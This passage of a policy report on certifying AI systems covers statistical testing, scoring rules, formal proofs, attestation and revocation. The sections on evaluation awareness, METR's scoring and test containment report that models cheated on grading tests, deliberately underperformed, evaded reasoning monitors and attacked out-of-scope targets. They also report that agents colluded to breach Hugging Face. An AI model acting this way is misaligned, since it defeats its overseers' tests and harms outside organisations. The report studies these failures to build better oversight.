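The method is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. A chatbot can write almost anything, whereas a braking system has few possible answers, so someone has to decide which of the chatbot's answers count as failures. An authority would also find it hard to define ε for a product that people use for poetry, tax returns and chemistry. When researchers added random typing errors to the text given to language models, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. RoMA's estimates were still close in one comparison (94.44% against a true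 94.61%), but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. They exclude malicious attacks and inputs outside ε, and they warn that sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failure, so an unsafe system could be certified.

The first stage is useful even where the second doesn't work. The hospital network could decide that at most 1 letter in 10,000 may disclose another patient's data. Vendors would then know they need about 30,000 independent clean letters, and patients could object that the limit is too high.

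### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does afterwards. An AI model may behave differently if it can tell when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They look for it in the model's internal computations and in its written reasoning, which may include remarks that a scenario looks artificial.

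Developers' system cards, the safety reports published with new models, now regularly describe models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic found "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8, though with only modest effects on behaviour. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, so counting such remarks would miss some cases. A system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes the same problem in that earlier model.

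Internal measurements can reveal some of what a model's written reasoning leaves out. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview's computations showed signs that it suspected a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length. The two figures come from different tests and methods, so they do not show that Astra is more aware of being tested.

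A single percentage may not even describe one model well. In eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant, so a model that ranked high on one measure could rank low on another. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance specifically to the belief that a request is a test of the model's capabilities. An examiner may therefore overestimate the danger of a model that follows a dangerous instruction because it takes the exercise for a skills test, and will underestimate the danger of one that refuses because it suspects a safety test.

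Reading a model's reasoning can help an examiner detect whether it deliberately underperformed on a test, but finding nothing suspicious doesn't rule that out. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, largely in tests where researchers had told it to try. In some of these tests, Sify reports, Astra deliberately did badly on an evaluation without being caught. These results are weak evidence of what Astra would do unprompted, and OpenAI judged it less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions.

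The engineers in Gujarat dealt with a similar problem by visiting factories unannounced. After approval, a certifier could have experts grade a random sample of the letters that version 3.1 writes for real patients. The agent would have no artificial scenario to detect. But this check finds faults only after patients have been exposed to them, so it can't replace the examination.

### One model, three scores

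A test result also depends on how the examiner scores it. The non-profit evaluator METR measures a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person, not the model, would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person a whole day.

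GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

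| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend.

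If a licensing rule required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the same test data could put the model on either side of the line, depending on the scoring rule. A certifier should therefore fix the scoring rule before the test. The right rule depends on what the test is meant to find out. A hospital that wants to know whether an agent does its job should count cheating as failure. An authority that wants to know how dangerous a model could be shouldn't simply mark it down for breaking into the test software, because breaking into software is one of the abilities the authority is worried about.

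METR took some comfort from how easy the cheating was to see. OpenAI had shared internal incidents with METR and had avoided training the model on its written reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't settle whether such a model really behaves better or just hides its faults, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also cautions against treating its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

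### When the test does the damage

To find out the worst a model can do, an examiner may have to switch off its safeguards and give it something to attack. If the test environment fails to contain the model, the test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Hugging Face was not their assigned target and had not agreed to take part in the evaluation.

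AI models have also escaped other test and training environments. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. That incident became known in September.

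These incidents weaken the case for one part of Scherer's scheme, the exemption of pre-certification testing from strict liability. Scherer meant the exemption to encourage careful testing, but it would leave a victim such as Hugging Face to prove negligence. The incidents also strengthen the case for licensing development as well as release, since a whitelist of released products doesn't cover a model that is still being tested. A certifier would need rules for its own laboratory, such as cutting off internet access, using separate credentials and having someone monitor each test who can stop it.

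OpenAI later built an evaluation to check whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported at Astra's launch that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a different test. With OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

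A certifier who had only OpenAI's result would have concluded that Astra stays within its limits. The two tests differed in their tasks and conditions, so both results may be correct. OpenAI found no failures in a test modelled on one known incident, and developers naturally try hardest to fix the failures they know about. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

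### Running only what carries a proof

A test samples only some cases, so Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that cover all of them. Their chips would accept only proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof for the hardware to check. The idea of proof-carrying code comes from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work between people and AI. People write the specification, with help from AI. An AI system then learns to do the task, probably as a neural network, since neural networks are very good at learning. Next, AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code, by writing the code directly or by extracting it from the network's inner workings. Finally, AI writes the proof, but it is never allowed to write the proof-checker.

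A proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. One checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, is only 300 lines long. A dishonest AI could submit a false proof, but a correct checker would reject it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. Because any computer has a finite number of states, they infer from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. It follows that a true property has a proof, but not that anyone can find the proof in time. A safe system could still be refused because its proof is too long or difficult.

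Proof works for some ordinary software. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS that used formally verified components, including the small operating-system kernel seL4. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that these components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code, in which case the method might become available only after the systems it was supposed to control.

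### The problem of specifying harm

A proof shows only that software meets its specification. Engineers could prove that the hospitals' gateway lets no change of medication reach the records without a pharmacist's digital signature, because the change, the signature and the records are all data inside the software. They could not prove that a discharge letter will do no harm, because that depends on how the patient reads the letter, which other medicines are in the house and whether an allergy is missing from the records.

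The same difficulty affects Tegmark and Omohundro's example, in which an AI would design biological molecules only if they were provably safe for humans. Such a proof would need a mathematical model of the human body that leaves out nothing relevant. It would show that the molecule is harmless in the model, but a biologist would still have to judge whether the model is right. The Boeing 737 MAX would likewise have been dangerous even with a valid proof that its software matched a specification built on the four-second assumption about pilots.

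Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to specify a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and propose to begin with properties that are easier to define, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is a reasonable start, and secure computers would make it harder to steal a dangerous model. But it leaves out much of what a certificate of safety would have to cover, such as whether a chatbot's advice will lead someone to hurt themselves.

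Another reply is to accept a very small chance of error instead of demanding certainty. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, suggests a method in which a weaker party questions a stronger one that it doesn't trust. In an example from a computer science textbook, a man claims that two wallets are different colours, but the woman checking his claim is colour-blind. She holds them behind her back, switches them or not at random, and asks him which is which. If the wallets were the same colour, he would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

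Twenty questions give the checker as much assurance here as three million trials would under the 3/n rule, because the checker has a question that a liar gets wrong half the time. Nobody knows of such a question for testing whether an AI system is safe. Carlson proposes translating a system's rules of behaviour into numbers that a checker could test, but concedes that the field has no precise definition of "safety" to translate.

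Ammann's answer is to put probabilities into the specification. It might cap how much more likely a harmful outcome becomes if the AI acts than if it does nothing. While the system is running, a monitor would compare what happens with the mathematical model and flag any mismatch, and a simpler backup controller could take over. The monitor would catch some errors in the model that the proof could not. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful, and Ammann accepts that people will need to examine the specifications and assumptions more closely as proofs become easier to produce.

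### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim was close to Tegmark and Omohundro's. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers, which would have amounted to a whitelist based on proof.

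The programme has since given up much of that plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that it had cancelled its machine-learning strand. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the strand into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

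ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but it assumed that developers might keep high-risk models off the open market. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved this assumption. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

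The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Until 1 July 2026 it invited applications from teams to build and verify security-critical components, and from others to try to break them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The AI models that help write the proofs do not need to be certified, because the checker rejects a faulty proof regardless of what wrote it.

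The programme will end in late 2027. Its present aims are more useful for a whitelist's admission points than for its examiners. Engineers can specify exactly what the hospitals' gateway must do, and a failure there could let in every uncertified agent at once.

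## Checking that the certified model is the one running

Even a flawless gateway is of little use if a vendor can present the certificate for version 3.1 while running different software. The vendor might do this to save money or by mistake, or an intruder might have altered the agent on the vendor's servers. The certificate must therefore identify the software exactly, and the gateway needs evidence of what is running.

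### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The certifier hashes the weights it has examined, puts the result in the certificate, and signs the certificate with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed any part of the certificate, even the expiry date.

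The weights are only part of version 3.1, as the case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The certifier should also hash the system prompt, the list of tools, and the classifiers and their settings, then sign the full list of hashes.

A valid signature shows who approved a file, but the gateway must also check what the file is and where it may run. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) demonstrates a server cluster that checks a model's hash, its signature and a signed bill of materials, which describes the model and its licence. The cluster refused a model with a valid signature from the trusted key because the bill of materials listed a licence the site did not allow. Mikhalev tests the cluster every day with one model it should admit and six it should refuse, and confirms that the right rule blocks each of the six. The hospitals could test their gateway the same way.

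### Attestation at the hospitals' gateway

A hash alone doesn't show what a distant server is running, because a vendor could send the gateway the right hash and run a different model. With attestation, the evidence comes from the server's chip. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of the computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the server's owner can't read it or interfere with it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that the hospitals could adapt. If the vendor ran version 3.1 in a TEE, the check would go as follows:

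1. When the TEE starts, the chip measures the firmware and the software image by hashing them. The software then hashes the weights, system prompt, tool list and classifiers as it loads them.
2. The gateway sends a fresh random number. The TEE creates a pair of keys, and the chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the TEE's public key. The random number stops the vendor from reusing last month's report.
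3. The gateway checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, compares the measurements with those in the certificate, and confirms that the certificate is still valid.
4. If everything matches, the gateway encrypts an access key for the patient records with the TEE's public key. Only that TEE can decrypt it. If the vendor has loaded a fine-tuned copy, the hashes differ and the gateway releases nothing.

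The report has to include the TEE's public key. Otherwise the vendor could get a report from a genuine copy of version 3.1 and then connect a different agent.

Passing this check means the certified software is running on a genuine chip, but it provides no new evidence that the software is safe. For example, version 3.1 would have passed on the day the nurse found that it could reveal another patient's history.

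The check also covers only what the TEE measures. If an administrator can edit the system prompt after start-up, the agent could start giving far more harmful answers while the measurements stay the same. The certified software should therefore lock its prompt, tools and classifiers, or measure them again after every change. If the agent sends its requests to a larger developer's model over the internet, the gateway would also need a report from that developer, because the vendor's TEE measures only the vendor's software.

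The hospitals have to trust the hardware as well. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. Researchers have found several ways to attack TEEs. A gateway can use the measurements to refuse a software image with a weakness, but only after somebody has discovered the weakness. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which report to trust. But breaking just one of those products would then be enough to leak the weights.

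### Audits inside secure hardware

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol for audits in which neither side trusts the other. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Each encrypts its material and sends it to a TEE that it has checked by attestation. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE hashes the weights and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Because the weights stay secret, this kind of audit would weaken the case for the EU rule that gives a notified body access to the model only as a last resort.

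The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It used Amazon's secure hardware, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and the secure environment itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on GPUs that support TEEs could reduce the total overhead to about five times, but they have not built one.

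### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

Many customers reach a model through an online service that returns text but no attestation report. Song lists ways a provider could secretly save money, such as using a smaller model, compressing the weights, shortening the hidden reasoning or reusing an old answer to a similar question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those, or randomly mix answers from two models.

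*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for such mixing using only the returned text. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates a score for each answer:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, which is higher the less likely the advertised model was to choose that token. Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. Answers from the advertised model should score close to 0, while answers from another model tend to score higher.

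Honest providers complicate this because they choose their own settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and rarely document them. These settings mostly shift the scores of all the answers together. API-TAIL therefore adjusts the randomness setting in its own calculation until the scores balance around 0, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

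On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In simulated audits of 200 requests where another model answered 10% of them, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. But the method never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. Even when that release answered a quarter of the requests, the method raised an alarm in only 7% of audits. A vendor that ran version 3.0 under the certificate for version 3.1 would be making this kind of substitution.

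With a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, a hospital that audited an honest vendor every week would get three or four false alarms a year, so an alarm should start an investigation rather than end a contract. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can use it only for open-weight models. A certifier that had kept the weights from its examination could use it for a closed model too.

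Audits can be more sensitive if the provider cooperates. With *TOPLOC*, the provider records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and someone else with the model repeats the calculations to check them. According to MATS, a research training programme, a related method described in *DiFR* (2025) needed only two tokens of output to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Song notes that such checks work when the checker has the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random choices behind the answer. An ordinary customer has none of these for a closed model, but a certifier could require them.

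### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof could let the hospitals check an answer without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, which it can't later change. It then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 200-token discharge letter would take about six days. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the proofs would also benefit developers, by helping them detect tampering by insiders. It adds that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

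Anthropic released that prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Per GPU, proving takes about 72 times as long as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

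Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic's suggested uses for its system include helping regulators who allow only approved models. The prototype, FlashProve, is not ready for that. It can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, and a patient's record may be far longer. It also proves the output of a special version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals, and these small differences change the text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 answers generated in the usual way matched the whole-number version at every token. An honest provider that ran its model normally would therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve also offers a looser check, which gives less assurance.

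*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) also uses whole numbers but proves the complete answer, including where it stops and any random choices between words. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for the hospitals' 1,200 letters a day would cost about $77, which a hospital network could afford, but they would take up roughly 160 gigabytes a day. *Sable* is also unsuitable for closed models, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights.

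The hospitals could run the whole-number version itself, but the certifier would have to examine that version. In Solberg's tests, its most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and it scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network. An older system needed 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation for a model of the same size. Song's proposal also relies on random samples, which lets the provider keep its normal arithmetic. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that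 limit to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has produced proofs only for much smaller models than FlashProve has, so it is too early to rely on the method for large models.

### Which changes should void a certificate

Any change breaks a hash match, whether it corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt or replaces the model, so somebody has to decide which changes matter. Saparning's description of a deployment is a useful guide because it covers more than the model. Suppose five things happen to version 3.1 during the year its certificate is valid.

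In the second month, the vendor compresses the weights from 16 bits to 8 to save money. This may barely change average test scores. In one of Solberg's comparisons, a model compressed to 8 bits scored 81.9% on the knowledge test, against 81.8% for the original, yet the two disagreed on the most likely next token at about 5% of positions. Stronger compression can do more damage. A TEE can certify that one file is a compressed copy of another, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, but this shows only where the copy came from. The gateway should refuse the compressed version until it has again passed the original tests for dosing errors and disclosure.

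One hospital then fine-tunes its copy on its own letters. This can weaken the model's refusals even if nobody intends it, so the hospital's copy should lose the certificate until a certifier has examined it. The other eleven hospitals can keep using their copies.

The third change is an update to the safety classifier, which doesn't alter the model's weights or their hash. The certificate can remain valid if the vendor follows the rule suggested for Fable 5's safeguards, which requires notice of every change and a short check before any safeguard is loosened.

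Next, the vendor gives the agent a new tool. A tool that looks up the spelling of drug names needs little review, but one that changes prescriptions directly would remove the pharmacist's approval. The whole examination depended on that approval, so adding such a tool should void the certificate immediately. This could be the most dangerous of the five changes, even though the model itself stays the same.

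Finally, the vendor releases version 3.2, built on a newer language model. It needs its own certificate because tests of the old model are poor evidence about the new one. The certifier could still reuse its findings about the vendor's procedures and any unchanged parts.

### Change plans agreed in advance

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that substantially modified its agent through fine-tuning would become responsible for the result. The rule is flexible, but people often have to argue about whether a change is substantial after someone has proposed it. A provider that assesses its own system also makes the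 first judgement on this.

The US Food and Drug Administration can settle more of this in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, what results count as a pass, and what risks the changes could bring. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

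Like the American system, European law exempts some changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. The American plan is the better template for a whitelist because the gateway's operators would know in advance which changes to accept. A plan for version 3.1 could allow compression to 8 bits if the smaller model passes a test on 5,000 letters, and a tighter classifier if it still lets through letters about infections. It could exclude any tool that writes to the patient records. After each permitted change, the certifier would add the new hashes to the certificate.

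A plan should also require a count of every attempted change, including compressed copies that failed the tests, and a comparison of each update with the version the certifier originally examined. Without that comparison, ten small declines, each acceptable next to the one before, could add up to a large one.

### Expiry and revocation

A certificate can become unreliable even when the software stays the same, because attackers discover new jailbreaks and the hospitals' work changes. An expiry date forces a new examination. Twelve months suits a language-model agent better than the four or five years that the EU allows, because most of what the examiner knew about attacks will be out of date long before four years have passed.

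Expiry is too slow for the fault that the nurse found, so the certifier also needs a revocation list, which is a signed and dated list of certificates it has withdrawn. The gateway downloads the latest list and refuses any agent whose certificate is on it. It must also close any connections those agents already have open, or an agent that logged in that morning could keep working all day.

Saparning includes the revocation status in the certificate, but a copy that a hospital saved last month would still show the old status, so the gateway has to look up the current one. Saparning also proposes publishing revocations in a shared public log, so that hospitals, insurers and regulators all see the same information.

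Revocations need to reach the hospitals' gateways quickly, because a withdrawn agent stays in use until they do. If the gateways download the list once a day, the agent could write up to 1,200 more letters, compared with about four if they download it every five minutes. Publishing a revocation may also alert attackers to the fault, which makes a gateway that updates slowly an attractive target.

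The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. Many web browsers load a page even when they can't check whether its certificate has been revoked, so an attacker who blocks the check can keep using a revoked certificate. The gateway could avoid this by refusing every agent until it can reach the list, but a network fault could then halt discharges in all twelve hospitals. Certificates that last only a day are a compromise. The certifier renews them automatically and withdraws an agent by not renewing its certificate, so blocking the connection can't keep that agent running for long, and a brief fault doesn't halt discharges. The hospitals would still need the list, because a day is too long to wait after a discovery like the nurse's.

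Revoking a version's certificate must also block the versions derived from it. The compressed and fine-tuned versions of 3.1 have their own hashes, so if the revocation list included only the original, the gateway would let them through with the same fault. Each certificate should therefore name the version from which the software was derived, and the gateway should refuse all descendants of a withdrawn version until the certifier has checked them.

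## Where uncertified systems are kept out

The hospitals' gateway is useful because an agent has to pass through it to reach the patient records. A whitelist that covers more than one network needs other checkpoints that AI systems can't easily avoid. Every system needs chips, and many developers rent theirs from a cloud provider. Agents that act for people also depend on websites, payment networks and marketplaces, and vendors that want government work have to satisfy public buyers.

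| Admission point | What it can check | Who keeps the list | How an uncertified system gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Which chips connect and how much computing they do | A chip maker or government | It runs on older chips, or on too few to matter |
| Cloud providers | The customer's identity and, with attestation, the software | Each provider | Its developer buys hardware or changes provider |
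| Websites | Which company operates an agent | The site, or a service it hires | It acts through the user's own browser |
| Payment networks | Whether the agent is registered and the customer agreed to the purchase | Card companies | It types in a card number as a person would |
| App and agent marketplaces | The product submitted for listing | The marketplace's owner | Users reach it on the web or download it directly |
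| Public procurement | Whatever the contract requires | The public buyer | Its vendor sells to private customers |

### Lists inside chips

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes several controls that chip makers could build into hardware. One is a list, stored on each chip, of the other chips it may exchange data with. The hardware blocks connections to all others. Another is a metered licence, which lets a chip do a set amount of computing before it needs new permission from an authority. If the authority refuses, the model stops running. Chips could also shut down when outside an approved location.

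A list of connections limits how many chips can work together, and therefore how large a model they can train in a reasonable time. The Future of Life Institute proposes capping training runs at 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish a run of that size in about ten months, while a cluster limited to 1,000 chips would take about 80 years. The lists would also have to cover slower links between clusters, or a developer could join a hundred small clusters into a large one.

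However, these lists cover chips, not models, so they don't distinguish a certified model from an uncertified one of the same size. They also do little about already trained models, because many open-weight models run on a single eight-chip server. A metered licence could come closer to a whitelist of models if the authority required an attestation report before each renewal.

Aguirre claims that the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of such a scheme. He notes that many phones install only approved operating systems, and that makers of data-centre processors already lock and unlock some features remotely. His first version would rely on ordinary law and the chips' terms of use, with the hardware as a backstop. Only a few large companies make these chips, so he expects that a government could check compliance without watching everyone who uses a computer.

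His claim is plausible for reporting but weaker for refusal. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported attestation since the H100, which went on sale in 2022, so they can already report to a gateway, on request, what they are running. But they will run any model their owner loads. To refuse a model reliably, a chip would need a list its owner can't rewrite and a meter its owner can't reset, even with years of physical access. Firmware updates might add weak versions of both to existing chips. Strong versions would probably need new hardware, and the chips already sold would stay outside the scheme until they wore out or were replaced.

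### Approving models as Apple approves apps

A proposal on an internet forum goes further: chip makers would approve each model, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone. Developers would register with the chip maker and submit their models. Every graphics chip, including those in home computers, would regularly download an updated list of approved models and run only those. Old chips would at first get the list through an update, but owners would have to trade them in by a deadline, after which the chips would stop working. Chip makers could take a commission of up to 30% from the developers of paid models.

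Chips that ran only certified AI systems would be a whitelist in the full sense, and they would cover open-weight models on private computers, which most other checks miss. The main technical objection is that a chip can't tell from the calculations alone whether it is running an AI model, because language models and many scientific simulations both consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The chip would therefore have to block every program without an approved signature, including games and weather-forecasting software. Even then, somebody could run an uncertified model inside an approved program that lets users write their own code.

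Owners would also try to break the lock. People have broken the software locks on iPhones and games consoles, whose makers had strong commercial reasons to protect them, and a single published method could unlock millions of chips. The proposal's supporters reply that an imperfect lock would still stop unskilled attackers, and some would prefer to move all graphics chips into supervised data centres. The commission is also a problem, because a chip maker that earned money only from approved models would have the same reason to be lenient as TRUSTe did.

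### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can turn away a customer without new hardware. It already knows who pays the bill, roughly how much computing each customer uses, and which models it offers. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a form of registration, in Friedman's sense, that would make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large models.

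*Keep the Future Human* proposes a similar duty for developers. They would report the computing used to train and run any model that exceeds 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ a second. The reports would be quarterly estimates at first and hardware-attested figures later. Aguirre thinks oversight could be limited to these measurements, with no access to the data or the models.

Checking which model a customer runs is harder. A customer who rents bare servers can load any model, and the provider may have promised not to look. Secure hardware makes the check harder in one respect, because the encryption that protects version 3.1 from tampering also hides an uncertified model from the provider. The provider would have to require attestation as a condition of the rental and stop any server whose report doesn't match a certificate. It would probably do so only for large customers, since the check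 costs money and a small customer can move to a competitor within a day. The check wouldn't apply to a company that uses its own data centre.

### Signed requests on the web

Websites have long tried to tell people from automated programs, usually by looking at the name a program gives itself or the internet address it comes from. Anyone can copy a name, and addresses change. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests instead. Meunier works for Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, and Major works for Google. Their method, known as Web Bot Auth, works as follows:

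1. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes a line that tells the receiving site where to find the directory.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site admits, limits or refuses the request under its own rules.

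The method is already in use, although it is not yet an official standard. Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, a draft they have since replaced, had no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

A valid signature identifies the operator, but it doesn't show which model the agent uses or whether anybody has tested it. The vendor of the hospital agent could use the same key to sign requests from version 3.1 and from an untested copy. A site that wanted to admit only certified agents would also need a certificate and an attestation report.

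Registries are the next step towards a whitelist. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), by engineers from Cloudflare and Amazon, describes a "card" on which an operator states who it is, what its agent is for, how often it expects to send requests and which keys it uses. A registry is a list of such cards. Cloudflare has published demonstration software that lets a website import several registries at once, so a hospital could combine one kept by a medical regulator with one of its own.

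Cloudflare also keeps a list that many of its customers rely on. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a bot or agent on the list must identify itself honestly, for example with a Web Bot Auth signature. It must also obey a site's instructions to automated visitors, limit its requests to a reasonable number, and have no record of evading site owners' preferences or attacking sites. "Signed agents" are a separate class. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* illustrates the difference with two of the company's own products. Browser Rendering doesn't qualify as a verified bot because other people direct it. URL Scanner is built on Browser Rendering but qualifies because its operator directs the traffic and signs it with its own key.

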